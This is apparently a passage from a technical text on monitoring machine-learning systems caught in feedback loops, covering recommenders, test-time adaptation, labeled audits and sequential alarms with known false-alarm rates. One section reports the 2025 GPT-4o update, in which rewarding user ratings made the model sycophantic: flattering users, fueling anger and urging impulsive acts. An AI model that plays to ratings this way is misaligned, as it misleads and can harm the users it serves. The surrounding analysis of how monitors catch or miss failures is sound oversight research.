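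The group without the recommender needs something in its place. Wager and colleagues added noise rather than turning the model off, partly because predictive models are often so deeply integrated into other software that it is unclear what should happen without them. A video site could show the newest videos or a random selection, but the measured effect would depend on which it chose. These users would probably also get worse service throughout the test, and slow loops require long tests, such as the one in which Luo and colleagues followed users for two months.

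Comparing people who get recommendations with people who don't measures the effect of recommendations, but self-reinforcing drift comes from the model learning from behavior it has influenced. To isolate the effect of this learning, the operator could train a second model only on the logs of people without recommendations and show its recommendations to another random group. The second model would keep up with changing tastes without learning from its own influence, though it would have much less data. The people without recommendations can also supply cases for a labeled audit.

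Withholding recommendations from one group of users doesn't reveal effects that reach everyone. If recommendations make cooking videos profitable, creators will upload more of them, and people without recommendations will see them too. Chaney and colleagues raise a similar possibility, noting that Amazon and Netflix produce content based on their customers' behavior. Both groups could then watch a narrower range of videos, and anyone comparing them would wrongly attribute the change to causes outside the system.

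### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

People also shape language models by rating their answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in reinforcement learning. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

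In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including the new reward, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favor agreeable answers. The company said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, most of OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But such A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to get. Like average entropy under TENT, those ratings could improve whether the model had become more helpful or merely more pleasing.

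Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy that could confirm this, and it launched the update because users had responded well. Cursor's developers, by contrast, noticed their coding model's problem because they were tracking how often it made edits.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, early use showed that something was wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

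This update is weak evidence about a long-running loop. OpenAI made several changes at once and has not published a test that separates their effects. Its account also covers only one turn of the loop, in which user ratings helped shape a new model, and does not show that ratings of the sycophantic model made a later one worse. Testers gave a warning before the launch, but OpenAI does not report how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

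## Labeled audits

A labeled audit checks a feedback loop against answers from outside it, whereas clicks, ratings and majority votes all come from inside the loop they are supposed to check.

### One sample, two gaps

Suppose the operator of the wildlife camera runs an audit every week. A script draws 250 of the week's pictures at random and saves the model's answer to each, with its confidence (the probability it gave that answer). A biologist then labels the pictures without seeing the model's answers. The draw has to be random because pictures that users complained about, or that were hard for the model to classify, would only show how it performs on pictures of that kind.

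The operator should track the accuracy gap, which is accuracy at launch minus audited accuracy, and the confidence gap, which is the model's average confidence minus its audited accuracy.

| Situation | Average confidence | Audited accuracy | Accuracy gap | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 91% | 90% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Harder pictures | 84% | 82% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Self-reinforcing drift | 97% | 82% | 8 points | 15 points |

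The accuracy gap is the same in the last two rows. A well-calibrated model becomes less confident as foggier images cause it to make more mistakes. But when a model trains on its own mistakes, each update that makes a wrong answer more likely also raises the model's confidence in it. Confidence and accuracy then diverge, and nothing inside the loop corrects this.

A widening confidence gap does not prove self-reinforcing drift. A fixed model can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and in the earlier example of majority voting on 100 questions, the gap between reward and accuracy grew while accuracy improved. To check whether learning widened the gap, the operator can run a frozen copy of the launch model on the same 250 pictures, which requires no new labels. If the frozen copy's confidence gap is 3 points and the current model's is 15, learning accounts for most of the current gap.

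The biologist can use the same labels to tell whether a herd has moved in. If the model labels 60 percent of the pictures "deer" and she finds deer in 58 percent, a herd has probably moved in, but if she finds deer in only 12 percent, the model has drifted.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether a model's uncertainty could replace labels. They gave a vision transformer ImageNet pictures with steadily increasing noise, with and without the adaptation method TENT, and tracked two measures of error. A monitor that received the true labels detected the excess error first. A monitor that used the model's uncertainty directly in place of its errors missed it in all but one case.

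The researchers' own label-free monitor did much better. After each update, it uses 1,000 labeled pictures from before deployment to find the level of uncertainty that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It closely followed the monitor with labels and detected a collapse the researchers had induced. However, checking its main assumption still requires labels from the live stream.

### How many labels

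If the launch accuracy *p*₀ is known, the number of labels needed to detect a fall to *p*₁ is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

The constant 1.645 sets a one-sided 5 percent level, so a model that is still as accurate as at launch triggers an alarm in 5 percent of audits. The constant 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so a model whose accuracy has fallen to *p*₁ triggers an alarm in 80 percent of audits. For a fall from 90 to 85 percent, the formula gives (0.494 + 0.300)/0.05 = 15.9, which squares to about 250 labels. The alarm fires when audited accuracy is below 86.9 percent, or about 33 errors instead of the expected 25.

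Small declines in accuracy take many more labels to detect than large ones. Detecting a fall from 90 to 88 percent takes about 1,470 labels, while detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent takes only about 70. If the launch accuracy is also estimated from a sample, detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent takes about 540 labels at launch and another 540 at each audit. At the 5 percent significance level, weekly audits of a model whose accuracy has not fallen also produce two or three false alarms a year.

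Rare cases are a bigger problem. If 1 percent of the pictures show a lynx, a random sample of 250 contains an average of 2.5 lynx pictures, and 8 percent of such samples contain none. Even if the model goes from recognizing 90 percent of lynxes to recognizing none, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the traffic into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number of cases from each. The operator could use the frozen launch model to define the strata, putting every picture to which it gives at least a 10 percent probability of "lynx" in one stratum. The current model would be a poor choice because, if it has stopped predicting "lynx", its lynx stratum would be empty. Suppose the launch model's lynx stratum holds 2 percent of the traffic, including all the lynxes. If 50 of the audit's 250 pictures are drawn from it, about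 25 will be lynxes.

To estimate overall accuracy, the operator must weight each stratum by its share of the traffic, *W*ₕ:

*A* = Σ *W*ₕ*A*ₕ, with standard error √(Σ *W*ₕ² *A*ₕ(1 − *A*ₕ)/*n*ₕ)

Here *A*ₕ is the audited accuracy in stratum *h* and *n*ₕ is the number of labels there. If accuracy is 60 percent in the lynx stratum and 90 percent elsewhere, the overall figure is 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 90 = 89.4 percent. Counting right answers among the 250 without weighting would give 84 percent and raise a false alarm. The standard error of the weighted figure is 2.1 points, compared with 1.9 for a purely random sample, so the extra lynxes reduce overall precision only slightly.

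### How late the answer comes

An audit's delay is the time until the next draw plus the labeling time. With weekly draws and two days of labeling, the result arrives an average of 5.5 days after a collapse begins, and nine days in the worst case. A sample drawn from the whole week can also dilute a recent fall. If accuracy drops from 90 to 80 percent for the last two days of a week, the weekly average is 87.1 percent, just above the alarm line. Drawing all the pictures from the last day would avoid this. Another option is to label about 36 pictures every day and test continuously as the labels arrive.

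Adaptation can fail before a labeled audit detects it. With a deliberately high learning rate, Schirmer and colleagues made TENT give every image the same label after a few steps. Suppose a collapse takes 300 batches of 64, or 19,200 images. A camera network that takes 2,000 images a day would need almost ten days to process that many, so a weekly audit might catch the collapse in time. A service that handles 50 images a second would need less than seven minutes, which is far shorter than the time between weekly audits.

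| Loop | How fast it can fail | What an audit offers |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time adaptation, busy stream | Minutes | Confirmation of failure |
| Test-time adaptation, slow stream | Days or weeks | An early sign, if audits are frequent |
| Language model rewarded for agreement | A few hundred training steps | An early sign, if some questions have stored answers |
| Retraining on generated data | Several generations | An early sign, before each release |
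| Recommender trained on its own log | Several retrainings | An early sign only with labels from people outside the loop |
| Loan model | A few retrainings | Confirmation, since defaults can take years |

Stored answers remove the labeling time. A developer who has an answer key for some of the training questions can check the majority answers at every step and catch the early decline that Wang and colleagues observed. Labels for an anchor set work the same way for classifiers. With scheduled retraining, the developer can hold back a new version until the audit is done, so a slow audit delays the release rather than exposing users to a bad model.

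### Using a few labels to correct many scores

Labels are expensive, but a deployed classifier produces a confidence score for every case anyway. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small labeled sample with a large number of predictions. To apply their formula to accuracy, let *f* be the model's confidence in its answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With *n* labeled cases and *N* unlabeled ones, the estimated accuracy is

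*A* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)

The first sum covers the unlabeled cases and the second covers the labeled ones. The estimate is the average confidence across the traffic minus the confidence gap in the audit, which is the average confidence on the audited cases minus the accuracy on them. Suppose the model's average confidence is 93 percent on all pictures and 94 percent on the audited ones, and it got 88 percent of the audited ones right. The confidence gap is 6 points, so the estimate is 87 percent. This is one point below the accuracy in the audit because the formula corrects for the audited pictures being slightly easier than average.

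The 95 percent confidence interval is

*A* ± 1.96 √(Var(*f* − *y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*)

With labels alone, the 95 percent confidence interval is ± 1.96 √(Var(*y*)/*n*). The predictions narrow it if *f* − *y* varies less than *y*, which happens when confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose the model is 98 percent confident on the four-fifths of pictures that are clear and 58 percent confident on the rest, and that these confidences match its accuracy. With 250 labels, the interval is ±3.7 points. Adding the scores from 100,000 unlabeled pictures narrows it to ±3.1 points, about as much as 100 extra labels would.

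Now suppose the camera starts labeling every picture "dog" with 98 percent confidence, while only half the pictures show dogs. The estimate is 98 − (98 − 50) = 50 percent, which is correct. But *f* is now the same for every picture, so it can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The interval widens to ±6.2 points, the same as the 250 labels would give alone. Part of this widening occurs because accuracy near 50 percent is harder to measure, and the rest because the scores no longer reduce the uncertainty.

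The plain formula can also do worse than labels alone if the predictions are bad enough. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight λ:

*A* = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ + λ[(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) − (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the best value is about Cov(*f*, *y*)/Var(*f*), which the operator can estimate from the audit. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that this value is closely related to the correlation between predictions and labels. A falling λ is therefore a small warning sign, since it means that confidence no longer correlates with correctness. With only 250 labels, though, the estimate of λ is noisy.

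The method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same distribution and that the model is independent of the audit labels. A learning system can easily violate both assumptions. If the labeled pictures are from Monday and the unlabeled ones from Friday, the correction applies to Monday's model. If the model has since trained on the audit labels, its confidence gap on those pictures will be too small.

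### Choosing which cases to label

In 2024, Zrnic and Candès introduced active statistical inference, a method that gives cases a higher chance of being labeled when the model's predictions are uncertain. It weights each labeled case by one divided by that chance to keep the estimate unbiased. Self-reinforcing drift undermines this sampling strategy because it produces high-confidence errors.

An active draw, which favors pictures the model is unsure about, can estimate the error rate more precisely than a random draw before the model drifts but less precisely afterward. Suppose an audit can label 250 of 10,000 pictures, and the model is unsure about 1,000 of them. A random draw gives every picture a 2.5 percent chance of being labeled. An active draw might give the uncertain pictures a 16 percent chance and the others 1 percent. Suppose also that the model gets 300 of the uncertain pictures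 wrong in either case. If the model has not drifted and gets only nine of the confident ones wrong, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the active draw and 1.1 for the random draw. If it has drifted and gets 900 of the confident ones wrong, the standard errors are 3.0 and 2.2 points. Each confident error found by the active draw counts as 100 errors in the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimated error rate by one point.

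*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows the same weakness on data where extreme sampling probabilities made active sampling much less precise than uniform sampling. It proposes estimating how good the uncertainty scores are and mixing the two sampling rules accordingly. For a system that learns from its own outputs, it seems wise to draw a large share of the sample uniformly, because the quality of the scores can change between audits.

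Newer methods extend this idea. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is designed for monitoring after deployment and chooses both which cases to label and which predictors to run on each case. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines active selection with a prediction-powered correction to estimate a model's error. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also uses predictions to guide labeling. All of these methods depend on predictions that carry some information about the truth. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) cites work showing how much the gain depends on the correlation between true and model-generated labels, and a collapse can destroy that correlation.

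Random sampling is the right way to choose which questions to label for an audit, but not for repairing a model. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with true answers to 20 percent of its training questions and majority answers to the rest. When the 20 percent were chosen at random, the model averaged 35.5 percent on six mathematics tests, no better than the 36.5 percent it reached under TTRL without any true answers. When their method chose the questions and also discarded some unreliable ones, the average was 43.6 percent, close to the 44.6 percent of a model trained entirely on true answers.

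### Labels that the model has influenced

An audit is less independent if the labeler sees the model's suggestions. The biologist may accept some wrong ones, just as users of an image tagger do. Suppose she accepts 40 percent of them. A true accuracy of 90 percent then looks like 94, and a true accuracy of 85 percent looks like 91. The five-point fall appears as three points, and detecting it takes about 440 labels rather than 250. If the launch audit was blind and the later one was not, the model appears to have improved from 90 to 91 percent. An operator who can't hide the suggestions from everyone can hide them for a random part of the sample and compare the two error rates.

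Some outcomes are missing because of the model's decisions. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 700, of which 5 percent default. The model was right on 95 percent of these loans. If 60 percent of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, its accuracy on all applicants was only 78.5 percent. If a model wrongly learns to refuse a whole group, no repayments from that group are recorded to reveal the error, and the audited accuracy on approved loans may even rise. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which occurs when a test result affects whether a patient gets the definitive examination, such as a biopsy. To estimate its accuracy on all applicants, the bank could approve a random 30 of the 300 it would have refused and give each a weight of ten, though this would cause some extra defaults.

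In medicine, a prediction can also change the outcome. Self-fulfilling forecasts, like the predicted deaths in Fybish and Susnjak's example, make a model look better than it is, while preventive treatment makes it look worse. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 60 percent risk of returning to the hospital, and follow-up care halves that risk for 80 of them. About 36 return instead of 60, so a perfectly calibrated prediction looks much too high. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes how to use deliberate interventions to test whether predictions change outcomes, and how to repeat the test during monitoring.

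Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose monitoring a model using only the patients who received no extra treatment, since the model has not altered their outcomes. The model's overall error rate on these patients would be misleading, because doctors treat more of the high-risk patients as they come to trust the model, so the mix of untreated patients changes. They therefore check outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. If the model is still accurate, about 30 percent of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent should have the outcome, however many others the doctors treated. This works if treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded factors, or if the bias due to unrecorded factors stays constant over time.

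One study tested the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients at a California hospital. A model trained on data from January 2018 to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. The first 200 patients set the baseline. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with the chance of a false alarm over the whole period limited to 20 percent. The alarm fired in late 2020, although the chart suggested that the change had started in May. The pandemic had altered who had surgery and possibly their health, and the hospital had changed its use of the drugs. Because the study replayed old records, it shows how slowly labels can reveal a real change, but not how well the method works when doctors follow a live model.

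In a second version, the model retrained after every ten patients. Feng and colleagues reserved 40 percent of the data for retraining and 60 percent for monitoring, because using the same outcomes for both would bias the monitoring. No alarm fired. When comparing a patient who became ill with one who did not, the model ranked the ill patient higher 63 percent of the time, up from 59 percent, which is still not much better than chance. Splitting the data also made it slower to collect the 200 baseline patients. Collection began in July 2019, and monitoring could not start until October 2020.

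In the simulations, detecting changes from untreated patients' outcomes took much longer when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent and the true risks changed most for high-risk patients. Few of the affected patients then remained untreated. Retraining also slowed detection. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 observations later for a retrained model than for a fixed one. After a small change, the alarm for a retrained model fired in fewer than half the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model. All these tests assumed that outcomes were known immediately.

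In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared six ways to monitor a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Each method paired one of three criteria with one of two kinds of data. In one kind, doctors chose the treatment, and in the other, chance partly decided it. The first criterion was the average share of high-risk and low-risk predictions that came true, and the second was the same share within chosen groups of patients. The third was overconfidence, meaning that some group's predicted risk was more extreme than its true risk by more than a set tolerance.

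In each simulation, the true risk rose by 10 or 20 percent after 500 patients, either for everyone or for a subgroup. The researchers set the probability of a false alarm over 4,000 patients at 10 percent. An additional, naive procedure ignored the effects of treatment. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when everyone's risk rose, partly because treatment had already made the high-risk predictions look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the procedures that allowed for treatment, the overconfidence check consistently had the most power, and its advantage tended to be larger when the decline in performance was small or confined to fewer patients.

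This supports tracking the confidence gap separately for different groups, although the simulated model's errors came from a change in the patients, not from its own learning. Partly randomizing treatment sped up detection only when the change affected patients who got follow-up care, and slowed it when the change affected those who did not, because randomization left fewer of them to observe.

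## Turning a signal into an alarm with a known error rate

If an operator tests a healthy system once a day, and each test independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79 percent.

The operator could divide the 5 percent allowance among the tests. With 30 tests, each gets 0.17 percent, but a monitor with no end date has no fixed number of tests to divide by. One solution is to give test number *i* a share of 6/(π²*i*²), because these shares add up to one over an endless series. The test on day 30 then gets only 0.003 percent, so it detects little except very large changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that dividing the allowance is also wasteful when each test uses all the data collected so far, because it ignores that successive tests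 largely repeat one another.

### Bounds that hold at every look

A betting game avoids the problem. Suppose the operator wants to test the claim that the wildlife camera's error rate is at most 25 percent. The operator starts with one unit of play money and bets on each labeled picture, multiplying the money by 2.5 if the model was wrong and by 0.5 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 25 percent, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1, so the game is fair. At lower error rates, the operator tends to lose.

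Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, implies that a player who starts a fair or losing game with one unit has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. An alarm that fires when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm, even if the operator checks after every picture for years. If the error rate jumps to 60 percent at the start of the game, the money typically reaches 20 after about 11 pictures.

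A confidence sequence turns this into a running estimate. It uses a separate game against each possible value of the error rate, and the values whose games have not yet reached 1/α form an interval. The game against the true value has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α, so with probability at least 1 − α the interval contains the true value at every moment. An ordinary confidence interval is narrower, but it gives this assurance only for a single sample size chosen in advance. In a common version of the confidence sequence, the extra width grows with √(ln ln *V*), where *V* measures the variation accumulated so far. This factor is 1.4 when *V* is 1,000 and only 1.6 when it is a million.

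Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the two kinds of bound on simulated coin flips, allowing an error rate of 10 percent. Both stayed within that limit when checked once. Under continuous checking, the ordinary bound's error rate soon exceeded 10 percent, while the betting bound's did not.

Their monitor for deployed models applies such a bound to labeled cases. Let *U* be an upper bound on the model's error at launch, *L*ₜ a lower bound on its average error from launch to step *t*, and ε the tolerated increase. The alarm fires when

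*L*ₜ > *U* + ε

Suppose the launch error is 10 percent and the tolerance is 5 points. In one of their simulations, 1,000 labeled launch examples left a margin of about 2.5 points, which would put the upper bound on launch error, *U*, at 12.5 percent. The alarm fires only when the lower bound on the average error passes 17.5 percent. If the average error never exceeds the launch error by more than 5 points, the chance that the alarm ever fires is at most the sum of the two bounds' probabilities of being wrong. This holds no matter how the data drift, as long as the cases are independent and the error measure has a fixed range. Labels may arrive late.

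The monitor can avoid raising an alarm over shifts that are obvious to the eye but harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently cause harm. Moving them within the frame did, although people would probably consider that the mildest of the three changes. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

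### Replacing the labels with uncertainty

Schirmer and colleagues extended this monitor to models that adapt during deployment without labels. It tests the hypothesis that the average error across all the adapted models, each measured on the inputs it handled, never exceeds the original model's error at launch by more than ε.

The monitor uses the model's uncertainty in place of each unknown error. Uncertainty is one minus the probability of the model's most probable answer, so a prediction of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for deer has an uncertainty of 0.4. Schirmer and colleagues use uncertainty only to separate likely errors from likely right answers. They don't rely on it equalling the model's chance of being wrong, as it would if the model were perfectly calibrated. The monitor flags a prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

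The average error is then

share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged

The operator can see only the first of these on the live stream. The monitor therefore replaces the second with its value at launch, where labels exist, and drops the third:

average error ≥ average share flagged − share flagged but right at launch

Suppose the camera is wrong on 120 of 1,000 labeled launch pictures. The monitor flags 150 of the 1,000, and the camera is wrong on 90 of those and right on 60, so false flags make up 6 percent of all launch pictures. If the monitor later flags an average of 40 percent of live pictures, the lower bound on the average error is 40 − 6 = 34 percent. Sampling margins might reduce this to 27 percent. The alarm line is the launch error of 12 percent plus a margin of 4 points and a tolerance of 5 points, or 21 percent, so the alarm fires.

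The bound's key assumption is that, on average since launch, any increase in false flags is no larger than the share of cases that are wrong but not flagged. In the example, suppose false flags rise from 6 to 10 percent of pictures. If another 5 percent are wrong but not flagged, the true error is 40 − 10 + 5 = 35 percent, and the bound of 34 percent holds. If only 1 percent are wrong but not flagged, the true error is 31 percent, and the bound is 3 points too high.

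Confident mistakes therefore cannot break the assumption. They increase the share of errors that the monitor misses, which makes the bound too low. The danger with a self-reinforcing system is that the alarm fails to fire when it should, and a limit on false alarms does not protect against that.

After every update, the monitor recalibrates its threshold on the 1,000 labeled examples from before deployment. It picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FN* + *FP*), where *TP* is the number of errors flagged, *FN* is the number of errors not flagged, and *FP* is the number of correct answers flagged.

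Suppose the camera distinguishes 20 equally common species, and the launch threshold flags any picture with an uncertainty above 0.30. The camera then collapses and labels everything "dog" with 98 percent confidence. Every picture now has an uncertainty of 0.02, so the old threshold would flag nothing and would not trigger the alarm. The collapsed model is wrong on 950 of the 1,000 labeled examples. Flagging all of them gives an F1 score of 1,900/1,950, or 0.97, while flagging none gives zero. Choosing the threshold again to maximize F1 therefore moves it below 0.02, and the monitor flags every live picture. For the period after the collapse, the bound rises to 100 − 6 = 94 percent, just below the true error of 95 percent.

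This works because the collapse also affects the labeled examples, which amount to an anchor set with answers. An operator could detect such a collapse more simply by checking the model's accuracy on those examples. Like any anchor set, they can miss damage to kinds of input they don't include, such as foggy pictures. In that case, the threshold doesn't change, and the monitor doesn't flag the model's confident errors.

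Recalibration also takes computation. In the ImageNet tests, the model adapted on batches of 32 images, so running it on 1,000 labeled examples after each update meant about 31 extra predictions for every live image. Reducing the set to 100 examples made little difference, apart from a slight delay when the images got worse gradually.

### What the tests showed

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with the adaptation methods TENT, SAR, CoTTA and SHOT. They capped the total false-alarm probability at 0.2, with 0.175 for the bound on live error and 0.025 for the bound on launch error. If the assumption holds, the alarm may fire at some point in up to one in five healthy deployments. This limit is loose by usual statistical standards, but it covers the entire life of the system rather than a single test.

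| Stream | What happened to the error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without corruption | Stayed within tolerance | Silent |
| ImageNet with severe noise | Passed the limit immediately | Fired in under 25 steps |
| Yearbook portraits, 1970–2013 | Passed the limit | Fired |
| FMoW satellite images, 2015–2017 | Rose steadily but stayed within tolerance | Silent |

The results were the same for all four methods. At 32 images per step, 25 steps are 800 images. FMoW, in which a model classifies land use, is the more useful of the two healthy streams because its data changed. But two streams are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, even though Schirmer and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds.

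The simpler monitor that uses uncertainty directly in place of errors missed the violation on Yearbook with every adaptation method. It also raised a false alarm on undisturbed ImageNet when the model adapted with CoTTA.

For the induced collapse, which used mildly noisy images, Schirmer and colleagues raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. The alarm fired shortly after the average error passed the limit. It is designed to fire only once the evidence shows that the error has passed the limit, so it can fire earlier only by chance or when the assumption fails. An operator who wants advance warning of a serious failure has to set the limit well below the error level that counts as serious.

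The monitor failed with T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the network's last layer. Both rescale the layer's class prototypes, the points that represent each class, at every step. This left uncertainty nearly the same across images at the start of adaptation, so no threshold could separate errors from correct answers well, and the alarm missed severe corruption. Replacing uncertainty with an image's distance from the nearest prototype gave a tighter bound. An operator therefore has to test the proxy with the adaptation method in use.

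### A second model that predicts errors

Schirmer and colleagues built on *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), which describes a way to monitor a fixed model. The method is to train a second model to estimate the first one's error on each case, and track the share of cases with a high estimated error. The estimates can be poor as long as they rank most cases in roughly the right order, from low error to high. In tests on tabular data, the second model explained only 10 to 26 percent of the variation in the errors.

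The guarantee depends on a stricter assumption than the one above. The average share of cases that the monitor flags despite their low error must not exceed its launch value, and unflagged errors do not offset an increase. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments. In the rest, the excess was often less than one percentage point, which they consider too small to matter much in practice.

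On more than 7,000 artificial shifts, the alarm detected 83 percent of the harmful ones, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. An alarm based on the average estimated error detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. The next test used census data, with models trained on one US state in 2014 and applied to other states and later years. The alarm detected 48 percent of harmful shifts in this test, and 1.9 percent of its alarms were false. The false-alarm percentages are shares of all alarms, so they depend on how common harmful shifts are.

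Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron, which trains a new classifier to disagree with the deployed model on recent data. On 1,700 batches of 100 cases from before any shift, Detectron raised 1,126 false alarms and their method raised none. On the largest batches, Detectron caught 98 percent of harmful shifts and their method caught 74 percent, but 60 percent of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4 percent of theirs.

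The method suits a fixed model better than one that keeps learning. An estimator trained at launch may have learned that foxes are hard to identify in fog, but it can't detect that last week's updates made the camera label deer as dogs. When Schirmer and colleagues applied the method's bound to adapting models, with uncertainty as the proxy, the bound missed severe noise in three of five cases, and its assumption failed in nearly every setting.

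A few true labels can replace the assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines many machine-generated labels in each round with a few true ones, which correct the bias as in a prediction-powered audit. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the machine-generated labels are, though bad labels delay the alarm.

### Betting on entropy

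Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, apply the betting game directly to prediction entropy. Before deployment, they record the model's entropies on ordinary unlabeled data. Each live entropy then gets a percentile *u*, its rank among the recorded values on a scale from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale and averages 0.5. After each input, the test multiplies the money by

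1 + *b*(*u* − 0.5)

where *b*, the bet, lies between −2 and 2 and may depend only on earlier inputs. A negative bet wins when entropy is unusually low.

Suppose a camera becomes overconfident and every live entropy is at the 10th percentile. With *b* = −1, each picture multiplies the money by 1.4, so it passes 20 after nine pictures. In practice, detection takes longer because the test starts with small bets and has to learn which way to bet. Because the bets mainly test whether the average percentile is 0.5, they can miss a change that makes half of the predictions more confident and the other half less so.

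Ville's inequality limits how often this test fires when the entropies have not changed, but not how often it fires when there is no harm. The test detected even the mildest level of added brightness. Bar and colleagues note that a change in the mix of classes might also trigger it, for example when a herd of easily recognized deer moves into the valley. The operator could prevent such alarms by running the test on random draws from a large anchor set, but successful adaptation with TENT would still trigger it.

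Bar and colleagues also use the bets to guide adaptation. Their method, POEM, updates the model so that its entropies return to their original distribution, instead of lowering them without limit. On severely corrupted ImageNet images, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7 to 67.4 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for the best entropy-minimizing method. As the entropies return to normal, the money stops growing, which mainly shows that the update achieved its objective. A model can have a normal spread of entropies and still give wrong answers, so the operator needs another signal to check its accuracy.

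The table lists each monitor's guarantee, which is a limit on the chance that the alarm ever fires while the statement in the second column is true.

| Monitor | Statement under test | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average error since launch is within tolerance | True labels |
| *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* | The same | Some true labels in every round |
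| Schirmer and colleagues | The same, for a model that adapts | False flags rise no more than missed errors |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Average share of high-error cases is within tolerance | False flags do not rise |
| Bar and colleagues | Entropies follow their original distribution | An accurate record of the original entropies |

### The cost of averaging since launch

The first four monitors in the table all track an average that starts at launch. A long healthy period therefore slows the alarm. Suppose the error rate is *e*₀ until a collapse at step *T* and *e*₁ afterward, and the limit is *c*. After *s* more steps, the average is (*e*₀*T* + *e*₁*s*)/(*T* + *s*), which crosses the limit when

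*s* = *T*(*c* − *e*₀)/(*e*₁ − *c*)

Suppose the error is 20 percent before the collapse and nearly 100 percent after it, and the limit is 25 percent. For a collapse at step *T*, the delay *s* before the average crosses the limit is then *T*/15, or about 67 steps for a collapse at step 1,000 and 667 steps for one at step 10,000. The width of the confidence bound adds to both delays. A partial collapse to 40 percent error takes much longer to detect, with delays of 333 and 3,333 steps. The alarm is also slower for a more accurate model. If the error had been 10 percent before the total collapse at step 10,000, the delay would be 2,000 steps.

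The alarm can stay silent in these periods without breaking its guarantee, because the average error since launch is still within the limit. If the model collapsed for 600 steps after 10,000 healthy ones and then recovered, the average would never exceed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues' experiment did not reveal this weakness, because they induced the collapse after only a few steps.

An obvious remedy is to average over a recent window. Suppose every step supplies one labeled case and the alarm fires when more than 25 percent of the last 200 cases are wrong. After the total collapse, the alarm takes about 13 steps to fire, regardless of when the collapse happens. But repeated looks are again a problem. A healthy model with 20 percent error has about a 3.5 percent chance of exceeding 25 percent in any given window. Over 10,000 steps, which contain 50 separate windows, the chance of at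 least one false alarm is about 83 percent.

Another remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any of them fires. A test that starts just after the collapse includes no older data to dilute the evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/δ steps. Controlling the average run length is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, since one will usually occur eventually.

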